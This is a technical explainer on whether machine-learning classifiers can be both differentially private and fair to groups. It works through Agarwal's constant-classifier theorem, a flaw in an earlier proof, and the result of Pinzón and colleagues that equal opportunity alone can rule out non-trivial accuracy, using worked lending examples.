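# Can a Learned Model Be Both Differentially Private and Fair to Groups? The Impossibility Results and the Ways Around Them

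## What group fairness and differential privacy each require

A lender that uses a model trained on past loans to decide new applications may have to show that the model treats two groups of applicants, such as men and women, alike. It may also have to ensure that nobody who inspects the model can work out what one applicant's record contained. Researchers have turned each demand into a mathematical condition. Group fairness compares how often a model gives the favourable answer to people in different groups. Differential privacy limits how far one person's record can change what a learning algorithm produces. Differential privacy is already widely used, including by large technology companies and the US Census Bureau, according to the US standards agency NIST. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to judge a claim to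 provide it.

Both demands bear on the group label, the sensitive attribute (such as sex or race) that defines the groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain why deleting this label from a lender's data does not ensure fairness. Other features often predict the label, so a model can discriminate without it, and the lender cannot easily compare the groups' results once it is gone. Yet applicants may want to keep the label private, and the law sometimes restricts its collection or use. According to *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018), US law at the time barred the use of race in developing consumer credit scoring models, and European data protection rules restricted or prevented even its collection.

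A trained model can reveal records from its training data even if the data itself is kept secure. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, consists of a selection of its own training points, so anyone who has the model also has those people's data. Removing names does little to protect people either. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, recount how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in 1997 in data released without names. She matched sex, zip code and date of birth against the voter roll, at a cost of $20.

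### Three fairness criteria on one table

Let A be the group label, Y the true outcome (1 if the borrower repays, 0 if the borrower defaults) and Ŷ the model's decision (1 for approval). Suppose the lender runs the model on 150 past borrowers whose outcomes are known.

| | Repaid (Y = 1) | of whom approved | Defaulted (Y = 0) | of whom approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0 (100 people) | 60 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
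| Group 1 (50 people) | 20 | 16 | 30 | 3 |

Demographic parity holds if each group receives approvals at the same rate:

P[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0] = P[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1]

The model approves 56 of 100 people in group 0 and 19 of 50 in group 1, so the approval rates are 0.56 and 0.38, a gap of 0.18.

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among people whose true label is positive, here the borrowers who repaid:

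P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0] = P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1]

These are the true positive rates. They come to 48/60 and 16/20, both 0.80, so the gap is zero.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, that is, equal approval rates among the people who defaulted:

P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0] = P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1], for y = 0 and y = 1

The false positive rates are 8/40 = 0.20 and 3/30 = 0.10. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, which is 0.10.

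So this model is perfectly fair by one criterion and unfair by the other two. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity a poor standard, and the table illustrates both of their objections to it. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would approve 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a gap of 0.20, which is larger than this model's. The lender could also reach demographic parity exactly by approving 28 people from group 1, all of them defaulters. Equalized odds always permits the perfect predictor and rules out equalizing approval rates in this way.

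Exact fairness requires a gap of zero, while relaxed versions allow a gap of up to γ. In the definition that Jagielski and colleagues use, a classifier satisfies γ-equalized odds if the true positive rates of any two groups differ by at most γ, and so do their false positive rates. The model in the table meets that condition for γ = 0.10 but not for γ = 0.05. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) keep the sign of the difference in true positive rates, which shows which group has the higher rate; γ limits only the size of the difference.

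Fairness can be measured on the training records (sample fairness) or on the distribution they came from (population fairness). The model's zero gap for equal opportunity is a sample result, based on 80 repaid loans. If just one of the 16 approved repayers in group 1 had defaulted instead, that group's rate would be 15/19, or 0.79, and the gap would no longer be zero. The group's 20 repaid loans also give only a rough estimate of its population rate. If the true rate is 0.80, the observed rate will typically differ from it by about 0.09. Jagielski and colleagues prove their guarantees for the sample and rely on standard results in learning theory to extend them to the population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, measures fairness on the population and gives the algorithm the whole distribution to learn from, which should make its task easier.

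Private learning algorithms make random choices, so the fairness requirement also includes a failure probability β, the chance that the algorithm outputs a classifier whose gap exceeds γ. If β = 0, every classifier the algorithm could output must have a gap of at most γ.

### What differential privacy limits

Fioretto and colleagues use a small example to show why those random choices are necessary. A company with 25 employees announces that their average salary is $500,000. It then hires Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can compute 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 and learn that Rick earns $630,000. Exact answers from two datasets that differ in one record can expose that record, even if each answer looks harmless by itself.

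Differential privacy therefore compares neighbouring datasets, meaning two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For a learning algorithm, the output is the trained classifier, so S is a set of classifiers. Definitions of "neighbouring" vary. Some add or remove a person instead of changing a record, and Agarwal compares distributions within a small distance of each other. A narrower guarantee protects only the group label.

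When δ = 0, this is called pure differential privacy. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it bounds the probability from above and below. Suppose an algorithm outputs a certain classifier with probability 10% when given Rick's original record. If ε = 0.1, changing his record can move that probability only to between 9.0% and 11.1%. If ε = 0.5, the range is 6.1% to 16.5%. If ε = 5, it is 0.07% to 99.4%, which is hardly a restriction.

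*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) presents individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, as a generalization of differential privacy, and the two have nearly the same mathematical form. The impossibility results, however, concern statistical criteria that compare groups. *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) draws this distinction at the outset.

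Approximate differential privacy allows δ > 0, where δ is roughly the probability that the pure guarantee fails. The value of δ must be very small, because an algorithm that published one of N records at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. A lender with 10,000 records therefore needs a δ far below 0.0001.

The definition mentions one changed record, but it has consequences for any number. If D and D′ differ in k records, pure differential privacy gives

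P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(εk) · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The proof changes the k records one at a time. This produces a chain of k + 1 datasets, each a neighbour of the next, and each step changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the combined factor is at most 2.7 for ten records, 148 for fifty (all of group 1 in the table) and about 22,000 for a hundred. The protection weakens quickly, and it has to, because otherwise the algorithm could not learn anything about groups. Jagielski and colleagues stress that a private model may well reveal that zip codes predict race, and a company could then guess a customer's race from an address. The model must not reveal more about an individual than such population-level patterns would show anyway.

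The factor e^(εk) is always finite, so under pure differential privacy, any classifier that the algorithm can output on one dataset has a nonzero, though possibly tiny, probability on every other dataset of the same size. A positive δ removes this guarantee, because an output with probability δ or less on one dataset may have probability zero on a neighbouring dataset.

If a lender runs several purely differentially private computations on the same data, their ε values add up. Any calculation on a private output that does not go back to the data causes no further privacy loss, so someone with a privately trained classifier can study it indefinitely.

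### How algorithms achieve it

The Laplace mechanism adds noise to a numerical answer. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked symmetric curve, with scale Δ/ε, where the sensitivity Δ is the most that one record can change the answer. The average size of the noise equals this scale. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of the average age of 10,000 people aged 0 to 100. One person can shift the average by 0.01 years, so ε = 0.5 requires noise of scale 0.02, and the published figure is within 0.06 years of the truth 95% of the time. The relative error is larger for small counts. With the same ε, a count needs noise of scale 2, and an error of 2 in the number of approved repayers changes the true positive rate by 0.03 in group 0 and by 0.10 in group 1.

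The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise and gives approximate differential privacy. For ε up to 1, a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ₂/ε is enough, where Δ₂ measures the change in the answer as a straight-line distance instead of summing the changes in each coordinate. The Gaussian mechanism can therefore add less noise than the Laplace mechanism when the answer has many coordinates. For the averages of 100 yes/no attributes over n people, changing one record can cause changes that add up to 100/n, but a straight-line distance of only 10/n. At δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian noise on each average then has about a third of the standard deviation of the Laplace noise, though for a single number it has more than three times as much. DP-SGD, the usual way to train private neural networks, applies the same idea at every training step. It clips each person's gradient, which is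 the change that person's record would make to the model, and adds noise to the total.

Adding noise to an answer can make it useless. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a seller whose three buyers will pay at most $1.00, $1.01 and $3.01. The best price is $3.01, but a price one cent higher sells nothing. The exponential mechanism handles such cases by choosing from a list of candidates. It gives each candidate h a score s(D, h) and picks h with probability proportional to exp(ε · s(D, h) / 2Δ), where Δ is the most that one record can change any score. The mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy.

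Suppose the lender has two candidates, "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", and scores each by the number of past borrowers it gets right. In the table, 80 people repaid and 70 defaulted, and one record can change either score by at most 1. With ε = 1, the odds in favour of "approve everyone" are e⁵ to 1, so the mechanism picks it 99.3% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the mechanism picks it 62% of the time.

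### Why accuracy has to be part of the question

Those two candidates are the constant classifiers, the ones that give every input the same answer. Trivial accuracy is the accuracy of the better one. Pinzón and colleagues write it as

τ = max{P[Y = 0], P[Y = 1]},

the share of the commoner label. For the lender τ is 80/150, or 53%, while the model in the table gets 123 of 150 people right, or 82%. Approving everyone with the same fixed probability does not help, because the resulting accuracy is a weighted average of the two constant classifiers' accuracies.

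A lender that approves everyone, whatever its data show, has perfect privacy. Its algorithm produces the same output with the same probability on every dataset, so it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0. Conversely, any algorithm with ε = 0 and δ = 0 must behave identically on all datasets, so it cannot learn from them. Choosing the better constant does require using the data, but the exponential mechanism's 99.3% shows that this can be done with little privacy loss.

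The same lender also meets all three fairness criteria. Its approval rate is 1 in both groups, among those who repay and among those who default. If it refuses everyone, all of these rates are 0. Either way, every gap between the groups is zero, in any sample and in any population where the rates exist. But a constant classifier can fail other criteria. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) also lists accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. Approving everyone violates it, because approval is the wrong decision for 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1.

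For demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, privacy and fairness can always coexist, at any ε and with γ = 0. They can conflict only when the lender also wants to beat τ. Every impossibility result on the subject therefore concerns all three requirements. This includes Agarwal's theorem that an algorithm guaranteeing both pure differential privacy and fairness can output only constant classifiers.

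## The view that pure privacy and guaranteed fairness leave only constant classifiers

The claim comes from a June 2019 workshop paper in which Cummings and colleagues asked whether a classifier can be both differentially private and fair to groups. They used two fairness conditions, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. For a lender, a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so equal false negative rates amount to equal opportunity. Cummings and colleagues concluded that in some cases differential privacy rules out exact fairness of this kind. Other researchers usually cite a fuller form of the result, that no purely differentially private algorithm can guarantee exact equal opportunity and also beat the best constant classifier.

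Cummings and colleagues add that this happens "even under full distributional access". An algorithm with such access receives the exact probability of every combination of features, group and outcome instead of a sample, so it makes no estimation errors. If an applicant's features fully determine whether the applicant repays, a non-private algorithm with full access could output the perfect predictor, whose true positive rate is 1 in both groups. A shortage of data therefore can't be the reason if a private algorithm is unable to do the same.

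In a summer school lecture, *Addressing algorithmic fairness through metrics and explanations*, Palamidessi (2021) said that for any ε, there are data distributions on which no classifier that meets both conditions is more accurate than the trivial one. That condition is easy to satisfy. If repayment were a coin toss unrelated to anything the lender knows, no classifier would beat a constant one, whether or not it was private or fair. Agarwal proved a more interesting version of the result, which is about algorithms. It states that an algorithm that guarantees both privacy and fairness must give up useful accuracy on every distribution, including those where a perfect and fair classifier exists.

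### Agarwal's theorem

Agarwal (2020), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, set out to correct the 2019 proof and to generalize the result. A workshop paper the following year completed the argument. The theorem concerns a learning algorithm M that takes a distribution D and outputs a classifier h. Suppose that

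- M is (ε, 0)-differentially private for some finite ε, and
- whatever D is, every classifier that M can output on D has a fairness gap of at most γ on D.

Then every classifier that M can output, on any distribution, is constant.

Agarwal sets no value for γ and requires only that neither group fare much worse than the other. The proof works for any γ below 1, so the result holds even when the permitted gap is 0.99. It also holds at any privacy level, so an ε of 100, which protects hardly anyone, has the same consequence as an ε of 0.1. The 2019 claim covered only exact equal opportunity, while this theorem also covers demographic parity and equalized odds.

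M can still select between the two constant classifiers, for instance with the exponential mechanism, so the conclusion is as strong as it can be for these three criteria.

The word "database" has an unusual meaning here. Agarwal follows the 2019 paper in treating the whole distribution, and not a list of records, as the database. Each point has the form z = (x, a, y), where x stands for the applicant's features, a for the group and y for the outcome, and D(z) is the probability of that combination. Two distributions are neighbours if their total variation distance is at most some fixed σ:

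½ Σ_z |D(z) − D′(z)| ≤ σ

This distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn D into D′. Suppose 40% of all applicants are in group 0 and repay, and 27% are in group 0 and default. If those shares change to 39% and 28% and nothing else changes, the distance is ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01.

An ordinary dataset is a special case of a distribution. A list of 150 records puts probability 1/150 on each record, so changing one record moves 1/150 of the total probability. With σ = 1/150, the list's neighbours that also contain 150 records are those that differ from it in a single record. The theorem also holds for finite training sets.

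### The proof

Privacy comes first. If M can output a classifier h on D, it can also output h on every neighbour D′, just as with ordinary datasets, because pure differential privacy gives

0 < P[M(D) = h] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) = h]

The argument uses nothing about ε except that e^ε is finite.

The next step extends this from neighbours to all distributions. Agarwal observes that a finite chain of neighbours joins any two distributions, however far apart they are. One way to build the chain is to mix the two ends in gradually changing proportions:

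D_i = (1 − i/k) · D + (i/k) · D′, for i = 0, 1, …, k

Each member of the chain is within 1/k of the next. If σ = 0.01, then k = 100 is always enough. A smaller σ needs a longer chain, but still a finite one. Since h is possible at the start of the chain, it is also possible at the end.

The fairness guarantee requires every classifier that M can output on a distribution to be fair on that distribution. Because M is private, it can output h on every distribution, so h must be fair on all of them. The same argument applies to every other classifier that M can output.

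Some algorithms draw from a continuum of classifiers, for example by adding Laplace noise to a model's coefficients, so each single classifier has probability zero. The same reasoning then applies to sets of classifiers. On D′, M must give zero probability to the set of classifiers that are unfair on D′, and by the chain it must also give that set zero probability on D. If there are finitely many kinds of applicant, M still outputs a constant classifier with probability 1.

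It remains to show that only constant classifiers are fair everywhere. If h is not constant, it approves one applicant and refuses another. The proof requires two such applicants with one in group 0 and the other in group 1. If the original two belong to different groups, they are already such a pair. If they belong to the same group, h either approves or refuses any given applicant from the other group, so that applicant forms the required pair with whichever of the original two received the opposite decision.

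Suppose h refuses applicants with features x₁ in group 0 and approves applicants with features x₂ in group 1. Agarwal puts all the probability on four points. Here τ now denotes a small probability, 0.01, rather than trivial accuracy.

| Group | Features | True outcome | Probability | With τ = 0.01 | Decision of h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | x₁ | repays | ½ − τ | 0.49 | refuse |
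| 0 | x₁ | defaults | τ | 0.01 | refuse |
| 1 | x₂ | defaults | ½ − τ | 0.49 | approve |
| 1 | x₂ | repays | τ | 0.01 | approve |

The classifier receives the features and the group but not the outcome, so within each group it must treat applicants the same way whether or not they repay. In group 0, 98% of applicants repay and h approves none of them, so the true positive rate is 0/0.49 = 0. In group 1, only 2% repay and h approves them all, so the true positive rate is 0.01/0.01 = 1. The false positive rates are 0/0.01 = 0 and 0.49/0.49 = 1, and the approval rates are also 0 and 1. The gap is 1 by all three criteria, so h is not fair on this distribution for any γ below 1. Since h had to be fair on every distribution, it cannot exist, and M outputs only constants.

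If h instead approves x₁ in group 0 and refuses x₂ in group 1, the same four points give a gap of 1, with the groups' rates swapped.

For a training set of 150 records, the corresponding four-point dataset has 74 repayers and one defaulter in group 0, and 74 defaulters and one repayer in group 1. It differs from the lender's real data in at most 150 records. Suppose M has ε = 0.1 and outputs some non-constant h with probability 10% on the real data. Changing 150 records can reduce that probability by a factor of at most e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, so M outputs h on the four-point dataset with a probability of at least 3 in 100 million. Nobody would notice an event that rare, but the fairness guarantee requires that it never happen.

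### Which criteria the proof covers

The thesis used a simpler distribution with only two points, each with probability ½: repayers from group 0, all refused, and defaulters from group 1, all approved. This is enough to show that h violates demographic parity, since the approval rates are 0 and 1. It does not work for equal opportunity, because nobody in group 1 repays and so the group has no true positive rate. Agarwal dealt with this by saying that h would be unfair by "any reasonable notion of fairness". The later paper added the two small masses so that every rate is defined. Their size does not matter, since τ = 0.25 would produce the same gaps, though a small τ makes the unfairness more obvious.

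Some of the criteria that Agarwal mentions do not fit the theorem as stated. A footnote in the later paper gives approximately equal error rates (accuracy parity) as an example of relaxed fairness. In the four-point distribution, h satisfies this criterion because it is wrong about 98% of each group. The error rates do differ if everyone in both groups repays, because h is then wrong about all of group 0 and right about all of group 1. But no classifier, constant or not, has similar error rates in both groups on every distribution, so under this criterion M could not output even a constant. The thesis also lists calibration, which requires a given prediction to mean the same thing in each group. A constant classifier fails that whenever the groups repay at different rates. The theorem makes sense for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds because constant classifiers always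 satisfy them.

The last step of the proof also relies on h giving each applicant a definite answer, as Agarwal's definition of a classifier requires. If a model instead approved each applicant at random, with a probability that depended on the features but stayed between 0.45 and 0.55, its gap would not exceed 0.10 on any distribution.

### The gap in the 2019 proof

Cummings and colleagues had attempted a shorter proof. As Agarwal describes it, they began with a distribution D and a classifier h that satisfies equal opportunity on D and that the algorithm outputs with positive probability. They then constructed a neighbouring distribution D′ on which, they argued, h violates equal opportunity. Because the algorithm is private, it must also output h with positive probability on D′, so it would sometimes output an unfair classifier there, contrary to its guarantee.

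The argument works only if the true positive rates of h on D′ differ between the groups. The 2019 proof gives them as ¼ − τ in group 0 and ¼ + τ in group 1, but Agarwal points out that both rates equal 1. The classifier is therefore still perfectly fair on D′, and there is no contradiction.

Agarwal traces the error to a misuse of conditional probability, and such a slip can easily produce the same figures. Suppose the repayers and the defaulters in each group each make up a quarter of all applicants, and h approves exactly the people who repay. If a probability of τ = 0.05 moves from the repayers in group 0 to the repayers in group 1, approved repayers from group 0 make up 0.20 of all applicants, or ¼ − τ, and those from group 1 make up 0.30, or ¼ + τ. But equal opportunity compares the share of each group's repayers whom the model approves. Those shares are 0.20/0.20 and 0.30/0.30, which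 both equal 1, so h still satisfies equal opportunity after the change.

Agarwal judged that the error could not be repaired within the same proof idea, though the statement was correct. For exact equal opportunity, however, a different choice of neighbouring distribution works with the same classifier h. Scaling every probability in the original distribution down by 1% frees 0.01, which is given to group 0 applicants who repay but have the same features as an applicant h refuses. The true positive rate in group 0 falls to 0.2475/0.2575, or about 0.96, while in group 1 it stays at 1. The new distribution is within 0.01 of the old one, and h is no longer exactly fair.

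This works for any non-constant classifier that starts with equal true positive rates. Such a classifier refuses someone in one group and approves someone in the other. If the common rate is above zero, adding a few refused repayers to the refused person's group lowers that group's rate. If it is zero, adding a few approved repayers to the approved person's group raises that group's rate. In both cases, the added mass can be as small as σ requires.

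The proof needs the long chain when fairness is only approximate. The gap in the example is only 0.04, so h would still pass if the lender permitted γ = 0.05. A small change to the distribution can break exact fairness but usually cannot break approximate fairness. The proof therefore has to reach a distribution far from the original, and only a chain of neighbours extends the privacy guarantee that far.

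In the later paper, Agarwal thanks Rachel Cummings for comments. Pinzón and colleagues repeat that the 2019 proof appears to contain an error but that the result still holds. Many other papers cite the result without mentioning the apparent error. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) presents it as established, but specifies that it concerns (ε, 0)-differential privacy and so does not contradict the algorithms of Jagielski and colleagues, which have δ > 0. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) omits that qualification and cites the 2019 work as showing that differential privacy, exact fairness and non-trivial accuracy are incompatible. That claim is too broad, because the first step of the proof fails when δ is positive.

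### How its authors interpret the result

In the same paper as their negative result, Cummings and colleagues present an algorithm that is private and, with high probability, approximately fair.

Agarwal concludes, more pessimistically, that privacy and fairness can be at odds and that anyone who wants accuracy will often have to trade one against the other. In the thesis, Agarwal argues that this is a practical concern because the US Census Bureau was about to use differential privacy for the 2020 census, and the government distributes at least $675 billion a year based on census data. But Agarwal also writes there that the theorem leaves room for reasonably fair and private algorithms in specific applications, such as dividing up public funds, and suggests approximate differential privacy as one place to look.

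Agarwal also sees the theorem as theoretical support for earlier experiments, including one in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that training neural networks with DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for underrepresented classes. The connection is loose because DP-SGD provides approximate differential privacy, which the theorem does not cover, and the networks in those experiments had no fairness guarantee. Group size also plays no part in the proof. The four-point distribution splits the population in half, and a non-constant classifier fails on it just as badly as it would if one group were tiny. The theorem would hold even if private training harmed every group equally.

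One of the two limits Agarwal names is that M has to work on every distribution, while real ones probably have what the paper calls "niceness properties". The four-point distribution lacks them. All applicants in group 0 look identical and nearly all of them repay, while all applicants in group 1 look identical and nearly all of them default. On this distribution h decides wrongly in 98% of cases, whereas refusing everyone would be right half the time. A learning algorithm without privacy would have no reason to output h on such data. The private algorithm has to be able to output h here only because h was a possible output on another, more ordinary distribution. If the lender could rule out such data in advance, the proof would need another distribution on which h is unfair and a chain of permitted distributions leading to it. Agarwal leaves open whether a similar theorem would then hold.

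The other limit is that every classifier M can output must be fair. Agarwal suggests that an algorithm could also count as fair if it produces a fair classifier with high probability. The thesis did not mention this alternative, although the proof depends heavily on excluding it. In the example with 150 records, M fails the requirement only because it might output an unfair classifier 3 times in 100 million runs, on data that the lender does not have.

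*How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) criticizes the result for relying on pure privacy and requiring constant fairness, and adds that the proofs do not adapt to weaker assumptions. It also objects that the result does not show how unfairness grows as privacy becomes stricter. The proof supports this objection, since it uses ε only to show that a probability is not zero and so gives the same result for a lender with ε = 0.1 as for one with ε = 5.

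## The view that fairness alone can rule out useful accuracy

Agarwal's theorem does not separate the effect of privacy from the effect of fairness. In 2021, Pinzón and colleagues dropped the privacy requirement and proved that, for some distributions of features, group and outcome, no classifier satisfying exact equal opportunity is more accurate than the best constant classifier. This holds even if the classifier can use the group label and make random decisions, and even if the lender knows the distribution exactly.

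This view depends on the outcomes being uncertain. If features and group fully determine who repays, the perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity, so requiring equal opportunity does not reduce accuracy. Pinzón and colleagues consider sources where one of two applicants with identical records may repay and the other default. They regard this as more realistic because records are incomplete and contain errors, and because sometimes only one of two identical candidates can get the job.

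When outcomes are uncertain, the most accurate classifier approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above ½. This can be very unfair. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 repay, whatever their other features. The most accurate classifier approves all of group 1 and nobody in group 0, so it is right 60% of the time and has a gap of 1. Approving each applicant with a probability equal to that applicant's chance of repaying still leaves a gap of 0.2. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share p of each group, and its accuracy is then

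½[0.4p + 0.6(1 − p)] + ½[0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)] = 0.5

for every p. A constant classifier does equally well. Only the group label helps to predict repayment here, and equal opportunity stops the lender from benefiting from it.

### An example where other features matter

Pinzón and colleagues give an example in which a second feature is also informative. For the lender, this feature could be whether the applicant has savings. The table applies the paper's probabilities to 800 applicants.

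| Applicants | Share of all | Chance of repaying | Repay | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0, no savings | 3/8 | 0.45 | 135 | 165 |
| Group 0, savings | 1/8 | 0.75 | 75 | 25 |
| Group 1, no savings | 2/8 | 0.75 | 150 | 50 |
| Group 1, savings | 2/8 | 0.80 | 160 | 40 |

The constant classifier that approves everyone is right about the 520 applicants who repay, so its accuracy is 0.65. The only applicants more likely to default than to repay are those in group 0 without savings. Refusing them is right 165 times, compared with 135 for approving them, which raises the total to 550 and the accuracy to 0.6875. No classifier can do better, so the lender can gain at most 30 correct decisions over the constant classifier, or 0.0375 in accuracy.

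This more accurate classifier approves all 310 repayers in group 1 but only 75 of the 210 in group 0. Its true positive rates are 1 and 0.36, a gap of 0.64.

One way to close the gap is to raise group 0's rate to 1. The lender cannot tell which of the 300 applicants without savings will repay, so it has to approve them all. It then loses the 30 decisions it had gained and is back to approving everyone.

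The lender can instead lower group 1's rate to 0.36 by refusing about 199 of its repayers. It loses the fewest right decisions by starting with applicants who have no savings. Three in four of them repay, so refusing four typically replaces three right decisions with one, a net loss of two-thirds of a right decision per repayer refused. Refusing all 200 turns away 150 repayers and loses 100 right decisions. The other 49 repayers have savings, and refusing them loses three-quarters of a right decision each, or 37 in total. The lender ends up with about 413 right decisions, an accuracy of 0.52.

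Refusing only a fraction t of the applicants in group 0 without savings does not help either. Compared with approving everyone, the lender gains 30t correct decisions, but group 0's true positive rate falls by 0.64t. To lower group 1's rate by the same amount, the lender must refuse about 199t repayers there, for a net loss of at least 133t correct decisions. Refusing people in group 0 who have savings only adds to the loss. Every fair classifier therefore scores at most 0.65.

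### The region of achievable errors and gaps

Pinzón and colleagues also describe the problem geometrically, plotting each classifier as a point with its error rate on one axis and its opportunity difference, group 1's true positive rate minus group 0's, on the other. If there are finitely many kinds of applicant, the achievable points fill a convex polygon. Both quantities change linearly with the share of each kind of applicant that the lender approves, so tossing a coin to choose between two classifiers gives a point on the straight line between their points. Each corner is the point of a classifier that makes no random decisions. Reversing every decision turns an error of e into 1 − e and a difference of d into −d, so the polygon is symmetric about the point (½, 0).

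Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) use the same kind of linear measure to find the most accurate classifier under a given fairness limit (*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*).

Fair classifiers lie on the line where the difference is zero, and both constant classifiers are always on that line. Usually the polygon extends past them along the line, and some fair classifier has a lower error than either. In the savings example, however, approving everyone is a corner of the polygon, at (0.35, 0), and refusing everyone is the opposite corner, at (0.65, 0). The polygon meets the zero line only between these two corners, so no fair classifier has an error below 0.35. The most accurate classifier has an error of 0.3125 and a difference of 0.64.

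If the lender permits a small gap, it can mix that classifier with "approve everyone". With γ = 0.05, it can refuse a random 8% of the applicants in group 0 without savings and reach an accuracy of 0.653. Similar mixing works on any source where an unconstrained classifier beats the constant ones. If the lender uses the better constant classifier most of the time and the more accurate classifier occasionally, it can make the gap as small as it likes and still keep the accuracy above the trivial level. The impossibility therefore applies only to exact equal opportunity, though with a small γ the improvement can be too small to matter.

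### Which data sources have the problem

The general theorem covers any set of features with at least two possible values. For each such set, Pinzón and colleagues construct a source in which every combination of features, group and outcome can occur and no fair classifier beats the constant ones. They divide the population into a risky part of group 0, the rest of group 0, and group 1. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the sizes of these parts and q₁, q₂ and q₃ their chances of repaying. Only q₁ is below ½, and approving everyone is the better constant. Two further conditions are enough:

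q₁ + q₃ ≥ 1 and p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ < p₃q₁

The condition on q₁ and q₃ means that refusing someone in group 1 reduces accuracy at least as much, on average, as refusing someone in the risky part increases it. The other inequality means that for each person the lender refuses in the risky part, it has to refuse more than one person in group 1 to keep the true positive rates equal. Together, these conditions mean that the lender lowers its overall accuracy if it refuses anyone while keeping those rates equal.

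Pinzón and colleagues leave open whether the data source must itself be unfair in some sense for fairness to rule out useful accuracy. This can happen even when both groups repay at the same rate. Suppose group 1 has 900 applicants who each have a 70% chance of repaying. Group 0 has 100, of whom 40 have a 40% chance and 60 have a 90% chance, so 70% of them also repay. Refusing the 40 risky applicants would make 8 more decisions correct on balance, but it would turn away 16 of the group's 70 repayers. To turn away the same share of repayers in group 1, the lender would have to refuse about 206 people there, which would make about 82 fewer decisions correct. Apart from size, the groups differ only in how much their features reveal about who will repay.

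This is consistent with the earlier *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019), which traces the trade-off to differences between groups in how well the available features separate positive from negative cases. The paper also derives a criterion for when collecting more features would ease the trade-off. Better information could remove the lender's problem without any change to the fairness criterion.

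Pinzón and colleagues also show that equal opportunity is compatible with non-trivial accuracy whenever each group contains some applicants whose chance of repaying is above ½ and some whose chance is below ½. If approving everyone is more accurate than refusing everyone, the lender can refuse a few applicants below ½ in each group, choosing the numbers so that both true positive rates fall equally. Each refusal is more likely to be right than wrong, so accuracy rises. If refusing everyone is more accurate, the lender can instead approve a few applicants above ½ in each group. Without a fairness requirement, it is enough for the population as a whole to contain applicants on both sides of ½.

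The savings example fails the condition because nobody in group 1 has a chance of repaying below ½. If group 1 had 20 more applicants, each with a 40% chance of repaying, the condition would hold, but the best fair classifier would be right only about 533 times out of 820, compared with 528 for approving everyone and 562 for the best unconstrained classifier.

The condition can also fail when a fair classifier does beat the constants. The arithmetic of the savings example leads to an exact test for sources with finitely many kinds of applicant. Let r₀ and r₁ be the repayers in each group as shares of all applicants, and let m₀ and m₁ be the lowest chance of repaying that any kind of applicant in each group has. If approving everyone is the better constant, a fair classifier can beat it exactly when

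r₀(1/m₀ − 2) + r₁(1/m₁ − 2) > 0

Each term is the accuracy the lender gains per unit fall in that group's true positive rate when it starts refusing the group's riskiest applicants. In the savings example, the sum is 0.058 − 0.258 = −0.20. If some applicants are certain to default, the lender can refuse them without turning away any repayers, so a fair classifier can always be more accurate than approving everyone.

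The loss can also be small. Pinzón and colleagues plot another source, with arbitrary probabilities, in which both groups contain applicants on each side of ½. The best constant classifier there has an accuracy of 0.62, the best classifier with exact equal opportunity has 0.85, and the best unconstrained classifier has 0.87.

### Later versions and other criteria

A conference version appeared in June 2022 as *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints*, with the same theorems and four-part example. It adds a comparison with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Pinzón and colleagues cite Corbett-Davies and Goel, who found that requiring equal and low false positive rates would force the system to decide almost at random for black defendants. By contrast, in the data sources covered by the theorem, the classifier becomes useless for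 both groups.

The journal version, *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (2024), keeps the main result and characterizes the conditions for compatibility, whereas the earlier versions gave only a sufficient condition. Pinzón says it also adds practical cases.

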